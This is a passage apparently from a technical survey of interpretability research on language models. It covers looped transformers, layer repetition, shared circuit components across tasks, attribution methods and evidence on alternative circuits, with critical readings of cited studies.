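A 24-layer model can in principle compute anything that a looped model with 24 steps can, because training could give its blocks identical weights. The advantage of looping must therefore come from which weights training finds. A looped model has to learn a repeated procedure only once, rather than separately in each layer that uses it as an ordinary model does. Saunshi and colleagues tested a compromise by training a 24-layer model with a penalty that pushed the weights of successive 4-layer blocks towards each other. Accuracy on maths problems rose from 29.3% to 36.4%, and perplexity and closed-book accuracy did not get worse. The blocks' weights ended up with a cosine similarity of about 0.98. At that similarity, two vectors of equal length still differ by about a fifth of their length, which may be enough for each block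 to store different facts.

In the largest test so far, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Ouro, a family of looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens (*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*). With four passes, the models matched ordinary ones with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. The ordinary models came from other developers and had different training data, so looping may be only part of the reason. The scores after each pass are better evidence of looping's effect. A version of the 2.6B model trained for reasoning scored 19% on a set of olympiad problems after one pass, 69% after two and 76% after four. But its score fell to 39% with eight passes, twice as many as in training, so the model had not learned a general procedure that keeps improving an answer.

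### What looping does to stored facts

Looping does not increase the number of facts a model can store. Zhu and colleagues trained looped and ordinary models with 1 to 40 million parameters on invented biographies like those Allen-Zhu and Li used. Both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter. This is expected if the limit is the information content of the weights, because running a layer again adds no information to them.

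Looped models are better than unlooped ones at combining stored facts. In another experiment by Zhu and colleagues, models had to evaluate arithmetic expressions with up to 24 operations, using addition and multiplication tables stored in their weights. A 3-layer model got 11% right, and the same model looped four times got 92%. A 12-layer model, which performs the same number of layer computations but has four times as many distinct layers for storage, got 35% with the same training budget. Looped models also needed fewer examples to learn to answer questions that require combining three facts. Better use of stored facts may partly explain why looping raised closed-book accuracy in Saunshi and colleagues' experiments, although a general reduction in prediction error would have a similar effect.

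Looping also changes when facts become available. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with an 11-layer block trained on biographies of 20,000 to 100,000 people. After each pass, the researchers measured how many bits of a person's details a trained readout could recover from the residual stream. With eight passes, the readout reached 95% of its final score after 48% of the passes for the smallest dataset and 84% for the largest. Models trained with eight passes needed nearly twice as many passes to reach that level as models trained with four, so the lookup was spread over the available passes.

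The delay was not necessary. When Massoli and colleagues trained the model to give the answer after every pass, with a separate readout for each, nearly all the information was readable after the first. So in any measurement that reads predictions out of intermediate layers, a fact that becomes readable late may have needed only a few layers, because training may not have rewarded retrieving it sooner.

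Some computations do need the later passes. Massoli and colleagues also examined a model that Kohli and colleagues had trained to follow chains of stored facts. The prompt names a starting entity and a list of relations, and the model has to find each intermediate entity to look up the next. The intermediate entities became readable in the order of the chain. The researchers then replaced the part of the activation that encoded the current entity with the same part from a different chain. Within one more pass, the model switched to the entities that follow from the replacement, and its final answer changed too. When the replacement came from a chain that had reached the same entity by another route, the model kept its original answer in over 99.5% of cases. This model uses the results of earlier passes to compute later ones, whereas Csordás and colleagues found no evidence that pretrained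 language models build up results across their depth in this way.

### Repeating layers in a trained model

If the middle layers of an ordinary model perform a generally useful step, running them twice might help even without further training, though results so far are mixed. A clear gain would support the selection account, because the transformation would already be in the weights and the experimenter would only be choosing how often to use it.

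*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) followed up a blog post by Ng that reported such a gain. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, repeating layers 18 to 22 raised accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Accuracy collapsed when a repeated or skipped block had layers on both sides of layer 6. The activations change abruptly at that layer, so the block's first layers probably can't process its output. Middle layers use similar representations, which may be why they can take their own output as input.

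*CircuitProbe* (2026) found that duplicating layers helped models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and harmed those with 7 billion or more, which seems to conflict with the result for Qwen3-8B. The gains for small models ranged from 0.4 to 10 percentage points on tests of 250 questions. A score near 50% on such a test has a standard error of about 3 points, so the smaller gains could be chance. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports larger gains from re-running the layers where activations are biggest. Qwen3-4B, for example, rose from 60% to 70% on a maths competition with only 30 problems. Trying many blocks and reporting the best one would also exaggerate the benefit, unless the final score came from questions not used to choose the block.

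Repetition works more reliably when training has prepared the model for it. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) found that repeating middle blocks consistently improved the performance of models that start training with few layers and gain more along the way. Such training often creates new layers by copying existing ones, so neighbouring blocks start out identical, and each block has to work on the output of a near-copy of itself.

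## Model parts that serve several tasks

Language models use many of the same attention heads and MLP blocks for different tasks. In a few cases, there is good evidence that a shared part does the same work in each task. Overlap between two circuits isn't enough to show this, because the circuits of unrelated tasks also overlap heavily.

### What counts as reuse

Two tasks reuse a component if it belongs to the circuits of both. The usual measure of overlap between circuits $A$ and $B$ is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of parts in both circuits by the number in at least one:

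$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

The index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no parts in common. Two random sets that each contain a tenth of a model's parts have an index of about 0.05.

A component can belong to two circuits for several reasons. It may carry out the same step of the same algorithm in both tasks, or it may do a different job in each. The model may also need it for every task, which could be true of an early MLP block that converts token embeddings into a form later layers can use. Only a shared algorithm supports the selection account, which holds that a prompt can select general-purpose transformations.

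### The circuit for indirect object identification

The best-known circuit in a language model is the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. It performs indirect object identification (IOI), such as continuing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Roughly, the circuit finds the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the other.

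The first step happens at the second "John", where two duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and two induction heads attend to the word after it. Previous-token heads have already recorded at that word that "John" came before. The duplicate-token and induction heads both write the position of the first "John" into the residual stream at the second "John".

The next two steps happen at the final word, "to". Four S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and copy information about it to the final position. Three name-mover heads then raise the logit of whichever name in the sentence they attend to. The S-inhibition heads' output changes the name movers' queries so that they avoid "John", which leaves "Mary".

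Wang and colleagues found these heads by path patching backwards from the logits, then tested what each group does. To check that name movers copy names, they passed the vectors of various names through each head's value and output matrices. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also separated two signals in the S-inhibition heads' output, one for the repeated name and one for its position, and found that position mattered more.

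In this circuit, the induction heads supply a pointer to a position instead of doing their usual copying. Finding induction heads in a circuit therefore does not show that the circuit uses them for copying.

The algorithm also predicts that the model should have trouble choosing if another sentence repeats "Mary", because both names are then duplicates. Adding such a sentence raised the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. An additional "John" had no such effect.

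The account is incomplete, however. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the margin between the two names fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They also searched for groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. The largest discrepancy they found was 3.09 logits, most of the model's normal margin. The model must therefore have other ways to do the task.

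### The same heads on a different task

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether a second task uses the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. In their Colored Objects task, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 small did this poorly, so they used GPT-2 medium. Before testing the second task, they found that GPT-2 medium has the same kind of IOI circuit as GPT-2 small.

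The Colored Objects circuit also begins with duplicate-token and induction heads, which detect that the question repeats the name of an object in the list. Three "content gatherer" heads then carry information about that object to the final position, and mover heads copy a colour from the list. When Merullo and colleagues blocked the content gatherers' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as guessing among three colours.

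The two circuits contain 32 heads between them and share 25, or 78%. Of the other seven, only Colored Objects uses the three content gatherers, and only IOI uses three inhibition heads and a negative mover head, which lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. The circuit for naming a year later than a given one shared only 22% of its components with Colored Objects and 17% with IOI. A circuit for recalling capital cities shared 25% with each, mostly mover heads. These percentages aren't fully comparable with the 78%, which counts only attention heads, because the year and capital-city circuits include MLP blocks.

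GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three listed colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, so they did not help. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, which raised accuracy to 93.7% with no new mistakes. Adjusting only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and adjusting only the negative mover head gave 78.1%.

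The rise in accuracy is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the researchers themselves directed the heads to the wrong answers. The effect on later heads is more convincing. After the intervention, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as the IOI circuit predicts. This partly supports the selection account. The weights could already suppress some options and copy what was left, and a small intervention made the model use that ability on a task where it normally doesn't. But the model had no working mechanism for deciding which colours to suppress.

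The overlap also depends on model size. The two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL. On both tasks, several of the important heads in GPT-2 XL were still mover heads. A larger model may therefore use the same method for two tasks but carry it out with different heads.

### Related tasks, languages and formats

Circuits for closely related tasks often overlap. Lan and colleagues (2024), cited by Li and Subramani, found that related sequence-continuation tasks share a sub-circuit. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) compares the circuits for ten string-editing operations, such as copying a string, in one small transformer. Operations with similar functions had overlapping circuits, and the researchers could combine circuits to represent more complex operations.

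*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) studied subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B and found that English and Spanish used very similar circuits. In both, an attention head writes the subject's number (singular or plural) along one direction in activation space, and later neurons read it to choose the verb form. Changing the activation along this direction flipped the verb's number in both languages. This shows that the two languages use the same signal, which overlap between their circuits alone could not show. The study covered only Gemma models and two fairly similar languages.

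In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian. For each format, they identified the 1% of MLP neurons that most influenced the answer. The average overlap with the neurons for digits was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian, which is small but well above the 0.005 expected by chance.

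Models that used more of the same neurons for problems in digits and problems in English also did better on the English problems, with a correlation of 0.75. The sample was only 13 models, and the correlation could partly reflect general ability, since a better model might have both more overlap and higher accuracy. But individual models were also more likely to solve a problem in words when it engaged their neurons for digits. De Varda and colleagues note that using the same neurons does not show that the model uses the same algorithm.

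Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked for more direct evidence in three Llama 3 models, using arithmetic in symbols, Python code and word problems. They found problems that a model solved in one format and failed in another, then copied the activations of shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85% in multiplication. Doing the same with an equal number of random neurons corrected almost none.

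Naganna and colleagues copied last-token activations from layer 16 onward and concluded that the formats share a circuit and that failures come from its activations. A simpler explanation is that the copied activations already carried the answer, since a linear readout could usually recover it from layer 19 in the 8-billion-parameter model. The experiment therefore shows that the formats encode an answer in the same way, but the model could still compute it differently for each format.

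Naganna and colleagues separately sorted the shared neurons by the pattern they respond to, such as results within a certain range or with a certain remainder. A neuron could have several labels, and on average 75% of them matched between two formats. Only 31% of neurons had exactly the same labels in all three formats.

### Finding circuits by attribution

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every part it tests, which is too slow for models with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution methods estimate all the effects at once. Let $x$ be a clean prompt, $x'$ a corrupted one, $a_c$ the output of part $c$, and $L$ the log-probability of the right answer. The simplest estimate is

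$$\hat e_c = \big(a_c(x')-a_c(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c},$$

which multiplies the change in the part's output by the rate at which the answer responds to it.

Estimating the effect of a patch from the slope at the clean value fails when the response is not linear. Suppose a part's output is −1 on the clean prompt and 3 on the corrupted one, and then passes through a ReLU. Patching in the corrupted value raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 3, but the estimated effect is zero because the ReLU's slope at −1 is zero.

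Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. With points at 3, 2.2, 1.4, 0.6 and −0.2, the average slope is 0.8 and the estimate is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, close to the true effect.

Relevance patching (RelP), which Arora and colleagues used for their neuron circuits, makes a linear approximation of the model for a given prompt. It replaces each nonlinearity $\sigma(u)$ with $u$ times the ratio $\sigma(u)/u$, and holds that ratio, the attention weights and the normalisation scale constant at their values on the prompt. The model's output on the prompt stays the same, but the gradient no longer depends on the local slope of each nonlinearity.

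### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

Li and Subramani used both methods to test whether circuits recur across prompts and whether they are specific to their tasks. They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard halves of a science exam.

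For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the top-scoring 10% of components (or neurons). The task's circuit consisted of the parts selected for at least half the prompts. They measured recurrence as the average share of each prompt's selected parts that belonged to the task's circuit. Then they set the circuit's outputs to zero and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing a matched random set of parts outside the circuit.

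They measured specificity as the drop in a task's accuracy when its own circuit was removed, minus the average drop when the other five tasks' circuits were removed. A gap near zero means the other circuits were, on average, about as important to the task as its own. In the table, extra damage is the additional accuracy lost compared with removing the random set, as a share of the model's original accuracy.

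| Parts | Method | Median recurrence | Extra damage | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 11% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 49% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 50% | 26.8 points |

Component circuits recurred across prompts but were barely specific to their tasks, whereas neuron circuits were more task-specific but recurred less. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave similar results. In Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons.

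The choice of method affected component circuits more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, whereas EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Researchers who use different methods may therefore find different circuits for the same model and task.

MLP blocks explain much of the overlap between tasks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks, and its EAP-IG circuits had about 23 components, almost all of them MLP blocks. Two random sets of 23 blocks from those 26 would have an overlap of about 0.79. Li and Subramani measured overlaps of 0.62 to 1 between tasks in the two Gemma models, so these overlaps are not evidence that the tasks share algorithms. The Llama and Qwen circuits contained more attention heads but also most of the MLP blocks.

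Removing most of a model's MLP blocks would probably ruin any task, so the gap of 0.7 points is weak evidence about whether attention heads are task-specific. When a circuit contains nearly every MLP block, too few remain outside it to build a properly matched random set, so the 56% figure is probably too high. RelP selected fewer MLP blocks in the Gemma models, where its circuits had specificity gaps of 13 to 14 points. Its gaps in the Llama and Qwen models were still close to zero.

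Li and Subramani also removed the shared and unshared parts of circuits separately, counting only components selected for every prompt. Removing the part that two tasks shared did the most damage in every task except addition. Removing the components that belonged only to the addition circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. Some components therefore matter much more for one task than for others, but addition was the only clear case.

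In Llama 3.2 3B, all six tasks shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head sent 76% of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text, which often means a head is doing little. Another attended to whatever mattered for the task, such as the digits in addition and the names in IOI. This head may do the same general job in every task, in which case the model reuses a general procedure rather than a task-specific algorithm.

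Neurons may recur so little partly because the prompts differ in content. A neuron that promotes "Mary" helps in an IOI prompt about Mary but not in one about Bilbo, even if the model handles both prompts the same way. Results for sparse autoencoder features support this explanation. Removing the features that recurred across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top features made the correct name far less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template and that the features that identify the name vary from prompt to prompt.

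### What would show a shared algorithm

Overlap between the parts used for two tasks is evidence of a shared algorithm only if the overlap would be lower without one. Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between addition and science questions, so high overlap between seemingly related tasks is weak evidence until it has been compared with the overlap between unrelated tasks, using the same method and the same kind of parts. Merullo and colleagues made such comparisons and excluded MLP blocks from their two main circuits, so their 78% overlap is less open to this objection than most component-level overlaps.

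Low overlap between two circuits is also weak evidence that their algorithms differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one copying task, varying how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits contained different connections, but connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

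Identifying important parts on one task and removing them on another can strengthen the evidence that they serve both. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, selected eight attention heads in Pythia-410M using only prompts made of repeated symbols, where the number of each symbol influenced a yes-or-no answer. Removing these heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points on a different task, which asked whether more written reports supported one claim than another, compared with 0.8 points for random heads from the same layers. Since both tasks ended in "yes" or "no", the heads might help with any yes-or-no question. Testing them on yes-or-no questions that involve no counting would help to rule this out.

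The most direct evidence that two tasks share a step comes from transferring the step's output from one task to the other. If the step is shared, the next step in the second task should be able to use that output, and the final answer should change predictably. The two runs should have different correct answers, and the transferred activation should carry only the intermediate result. Otherwise the transfer may simply supply the final answer, as it may have in the arithmetic experiment. The subject-number direction in Gemma comes close to this standard because it encodes one property and changes the verb accordingly in both languages.

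A test of this kind must also detect different algorithms when they exist. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of the models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and their method found differences in both the structure and the function of the circuits.

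## Several circuits for the same task

When researchers find two different circuits for one task, the model may have two ways of doing it, or the circuits may be two parts of a single computation. At least four situations can produce this result. They differ in what the undamaged model does and in what should happen when researchers remove one circuit.

| Situation | In the undamaged model | After removing one circuit |
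|---|---|---|
| Backup | One circuit does the work | A mostly idle one takes over |
| Parallel copies | Several circuits do the work together | The others carry on |
| Input-dependent mechanisms | Different inputs use different circuits | Only some inputs fail |
| Alternative subgraphs | One computation runs, and several parts of it pass the test in isolation | The task may fail completely |

Showing that each circuit works in isolation is compatible with all four.

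### Backup heads and the hydra effect

In 2022, Wang and colleagues found an early example in GPT-2 small, where backup heads take over when the name movers are removed. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found a similar response at the level of layers. When they removed a whole attention layer from a language model, another layer compensated, which they called the hydra effect. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so gives a network an obvious reason to develop backups.

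Some of this self-repair comes from reduced suppression rather than from a backup component becoming active. Head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small lowers the logits of names that the model is already about to predict. When the name movers are removed, the model predicts the right name less strongly, so the head lowers its logit less and the name partly recovers. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair in one narrow task to this kind of suppression.

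Backup behavior appears only after part of the model is damaged, so it isn't evidence that two circuits work side by side in normal use. Chen and colleagues make this distinction and argue that the circuits they found in GPT-2 small are all active in the undamaged model.

### Clocks and pizzas

The best-understood parallel algorithms are in small networks trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues found that such networks place the numbers on circles and use one of several methods to add them.

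The "clock" algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers. This requires multiplying their coordinates together, because

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points instead. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, and the midpoint between 0 and 2 lies in the direction of 1. Both pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and both midpoints are on the line from 1 to 7. Every sum has its own line through the centre, like a cut through a pizza, so the network can compute the answer from the line. Opposite numbers, such as 10 and 4, are a problem because their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. The networks reduce this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

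In very small networks, slight changes to the training settings or initial weights affected which algorithm a network learned, and some networks ran more than one algorithm in parallel. Makou and colleagues cite a possible example of parallel mechanisms in a larger model, Llama 2 7B. When that model reasons step by step, several pathways write the same answer to the residual stream, each using a different part of the text.

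### Searching for circuits that don't overlap

Chen and colleagues looked for different circuits on purpose. They left GPT-2 small's weights unchanged and gave each of its roughly 32,500 connections a switch. For each connection $e$, the search learns a number $l_e$, and a higher value makes the switch more likely to be on. It minimises

$$F+\lambda_1 S+\lambda_2 C+\lambda_3 O,$$

where the $\lambda$s set the weight of each goal. The fidelity term $F$ rewards right answers when the selected connections run alone, with all others set to zero. The sparsity term $S$ keeps the selection small, and the completeness term $C$ penalises it if the rest of the model can still do the task. After one search has returned a set of connections $R$, the next adds the overlap penalty

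$$O=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e),$$

where $|E|$ is the total number of connections. Reusing a connection from $R$ then has a cost.

This produced two subgraphs with 100% accuracy on indirect object identification (IOI), where the model must choose the name that appears only once. Subgraph A had 1,158 connections and subgraph B had 1,289. They shared 96, an overlap of 4.1%. On eight other benchmarks, pairs of subgraphs had accuracies of 91% to 100% and overlaps of 5% to 11%.

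Despite the penalty, the search reused about twice as many connections as chance would predict, although Chen and colleagues describe such overlaps as close to chance. Two random sets as large as A and B would share about 46 connections, an overlap of 1.9%. Without the penalty, two searches from different starting points overlapped by 18.5%. A and B also shared many nodes (the parts that the connections join), so they differ mainly in how those nodes are connected. Their nodes overlapped by 64%, compared with about 54% expected by chance.

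Chen and colleagues then repeated the search 20 times. The subgraphs averaged 929 connections and 99.6% accuracy, and only 11 connections appeared in all of them. The researchers take this as evidence against a common core. However, this is a very strict test, since a connection with a 90% chance of appearing in each subgraph would appear in all 20 only 12% of the time. The searches also drew repeatedly on a limited pool of connections. Together the 20 subgraphs used 7,382, while random sets of the same size would use about 14,300 and almost certainly have none common to all.

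### A circuit with three connections

The 11 shared connections alone still gave over 90% accuracy. Chen and colleagues searched for the smallest working subset and found a chain of three connections. It runs from the embeddings to the first MLP block, from there to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. This chain was right 86.7% of the time.

Head 7 in layer 10 suppresses names, which suggests how such a short chain can work. With no connections to its query and key inputs, the head has the same query and key at every position, so it attends evenly to the whole text. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head lowers the logit of "John" about twice as much, which leaves "Mary" ahead. The full model relies mainly on heads that find "Mary" and copy it, so it probably doesn't use the chain's method in this form.

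Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues banned all three, the search could not find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy. It found one once they split the prompts by the order of the names, and they concluded that no connection is indispensable. But splitting the prompts makes the task easier. In each half, the answer is always the first name or always the second, so a circuit can choose by position without detecting which name repeats.

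### Why removing one subgraph breaks the model

A and B do not appear to be independent copies, because removing either one drops accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing between the two names. Removing A lowers accuracy to 46.2%, even though 93% of B's connections and nearly 30,000 others remain in place. Removing B lowers it to 45.8%.

One possible reason is that the 96 shared connections include some that both subgraphs need. The three-connection chain is a plausible candidate, since removing any two of its connections ruins the full model's performance, but Chen and colleagues do not report whether A and B share it. The completeness term also favours this outcome, because it steers the search towards connections whose removal breaks the task.

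Cancellation could explain the result even without shared connections. Suppose nine parts of a model affect the margin between two names. Six add 1 each and three subtract 1 each, for a total of +3. Any three of the positive parts, run alone, also give +3. There are 20 such trios, and some pairs of trios share no parts. But removing one trio from the full model leaves three positive and three negative parts, which add up to zero, so the model can only guess even though the other trio is intact. This model has only one mechanism, the sum of all nine parts, but a search could report several circuits that each reproduce its full margin.

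GPT-2 small contains parts that make the right answer less likely. With two links of the chain removed, its accuracy is 31%, well below chance, so what remains tends to favour the wrong name.

Chen and colleagues say their circuits are "already present and active during standard model operation". The components may well be active, but the removal results suggest that the circuits are not independent copies. The pair of circuits is good evidence that the model contains alternative subgraphs for the task, but it is weak evidence for any stronger claim.

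### Different subgraphs with one mechanism

Makou and colleagues tested whether different subgraphs also behave differently. In their copying task, the input is five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again. The model has to produce the target. They ran the search three times for each range of word frequency.

Even repeated searches within one range gave different circuits. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits. But when a circuit found with one set of prompts was tested on another set from the same range, its accuracy was 99% to 102% of its original level.

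These experiments also show why it is misleading to count only the connections shared by every circuit. In Pythia-1.4b, the connections selected under all five conditions (four frequency ranges and a mixture) recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, while those selected under at least three conditions recovered nearly all of it.

In another test, the researchers took activations from a prompt with words in one frequency range and inserted them into a prompt with words in a different range. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activation at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a common mechanism than the transfer results, because the insertion was at the final position, where the activation may already contain the answer. The transfer results make this a clear case of alternative subgraphs.

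### Different mechanisms within one task

What researchers define as one task may be several tasks for the model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote several versions of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter but not the rule. They found a circuit for each version, limited to 5% of the model's connections, and tested it on the others. In 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, each circuit worked on the other version. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did.

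The 7 pairs came from IOI and from entity binding, a task about which object is in which box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object listed had a faithfulness (where 1 means matching the full model) of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

These failures are better evidence of input-dependent mechanisms than low overlap is, because overlap was similar for pairs that transferred both ways (a median of 0.54) and pairs that didn't transfer at all (0.45). But a circuit limited to 5% of the connections may also fail because another version relies more on parts just below the cut-off. A one-way success is even harder to interpret, since one mechanism may include the other.

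Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues, who traced circuits for single IOI prompts in three models and found that the circuits fall into families matching the sentence templates. The same name-mover head could receive quite different signals in different families while still copying the name. Whether this counts as one mechanism or several depends on how finely one describes it.

A search can also err in the opposite direction, returning one circuit where the model has two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B using an equal mix of arithmetic and entity-binding prompts. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as good as circuits found for each task separately. The separate circuits scored −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's tasks. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 98% were also in at least one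 of the separate circuits, so the search had merged two mechanisms, which the faithfulness score did not reveal.

### Counting explanations in toy networks

In a very small network, researchers can check every possible circuit instead of searching for a good one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 subgraphs that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network.

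They then tried to explain each subgraph as a set of logic gates, such as AND and OR, by assigning each neuron a gate that matched its activations. Each subgraph had an average of 536 consistent assignments, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

The researchers also did the reverse, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. Neurons counted as a match only if changing their activations affected the output exactly as changing the corresponding step would. The researchers tried only two algorithms and found 159 matches, with at least one for each. An explanation that passes this kind of causal test therefore isn't guaranteed to be unique either.

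Méloux and colleagues found that the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The number fell when a network had to compute several functions at once, at least for up to four. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

XOR is unusually easy to pass as a test because it has only four inputs. A subgraph answering at random would get all four right one time in 16. Language tasks have many more inputs and allow fewer subgraphs, as the drop with additional functions suggests. The counts are strong evidence that alternative subgraphs are common, but they don't show that the network runs thousands of algorithms.

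### Statistical tests of published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns the usual claims about circuits into three tests. Equivalence means that the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better on a random prompt. Independence means that the scores of the model without the circuit should be unrelated to the full model's scores. Minimality means that every connection in the circuit should matter more than an irrelevant one. The researchers approximated irrelevant connections by adding random paths to the circuit.

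| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Naming a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A pass in the first two columns means only that the test found no problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss one. The failures are more informative. The IOI circuit failed the independence test, so the rest of GPT-2 small still carries information about the task. This result is consistent with both backup and parallel copies, which the test can't distinguish.

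The published circuits were still far better than random ones. The IOI circuit matched the full model more closely than most random subgraphs containing 90% of the model's connections. But the researchers could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and about half of those in the circuit for naming a later year, with little effect.

### Whether the search manufactures circuits

A search over switches can choose from more than $10^{1800}$ subgraphs of GPT-2 small with 929 connections, including any that happen to give the right answers. Similar searches find working subgraphs even in networks with random weights. A subgraph may therefore do well because it leaves out parts that normally cancel, or because it puts a head in a state that never occurs in normal use, such as the even attention in the three-connection chain.

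Chen and colleagues' theory of their results arguably strengthens this objection. They prove that some pairs of subgraphs with little overlap must have nearly the same effect, because there are so many subgraphs and a limited range of distinguishable outputs. This counting argument would also apply to a model with only one algorithm. The proof also assumes that the effects of connections roughly add up and that the subgraphs stay close to the full model's output, so it doesn't establish that the matching pairs are faithful.

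Each of the 75 circuits that Makou and colleagues found did better than 100 random subgraphs of the same size, but an optimiser should beat 100 random draws whether or not it has found a real mechanism. The circuits also worked on prompts that the search had not used, which rules out memorising particular prompts but not a shortcut that works on every prompt of the same type, such as counting names.

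Circuits vary even when they are found without an optimiser. ACDC, an older method, tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. Chen and colleagues varied the order in which it examined heads within a layer, which should not affect the result. The IOI circuits it found averaged 353 connections, but only 174 connections appeared in every run. Li and Subramani compared two attribution methods and found that their scores for the same components on the same prompt had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Optimised switches are therefore not the only source of variation, although components whose effects cancel out can distort these methods' results too.

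The overlap between circuits also depends on the goal of the search. Chen and colleagues ran another method, Edge Pruning, with two goals. When a circuit only had to favour the right name, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6%. When it had to reproduce the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the least similar pair overlapped by 34%. They suggest that the stricter goal makes the method look more stable by keeping connections that the task doesn't need. The stricter goal also leaves less room for shortcuts, so at least some of the variety probably comes from the looser goal being too easy to meet.

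To show that two circuits run in parallel, researchers would have to disable one, leave the rest of the model intact, and find that the other's intermediate results and contribution to the answer stay the same. Measuring only the final answer would not be enough, because a backup circuit could restore it even if one circuit normally produces it alone.

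## Splitting the weights into separate mechanisms

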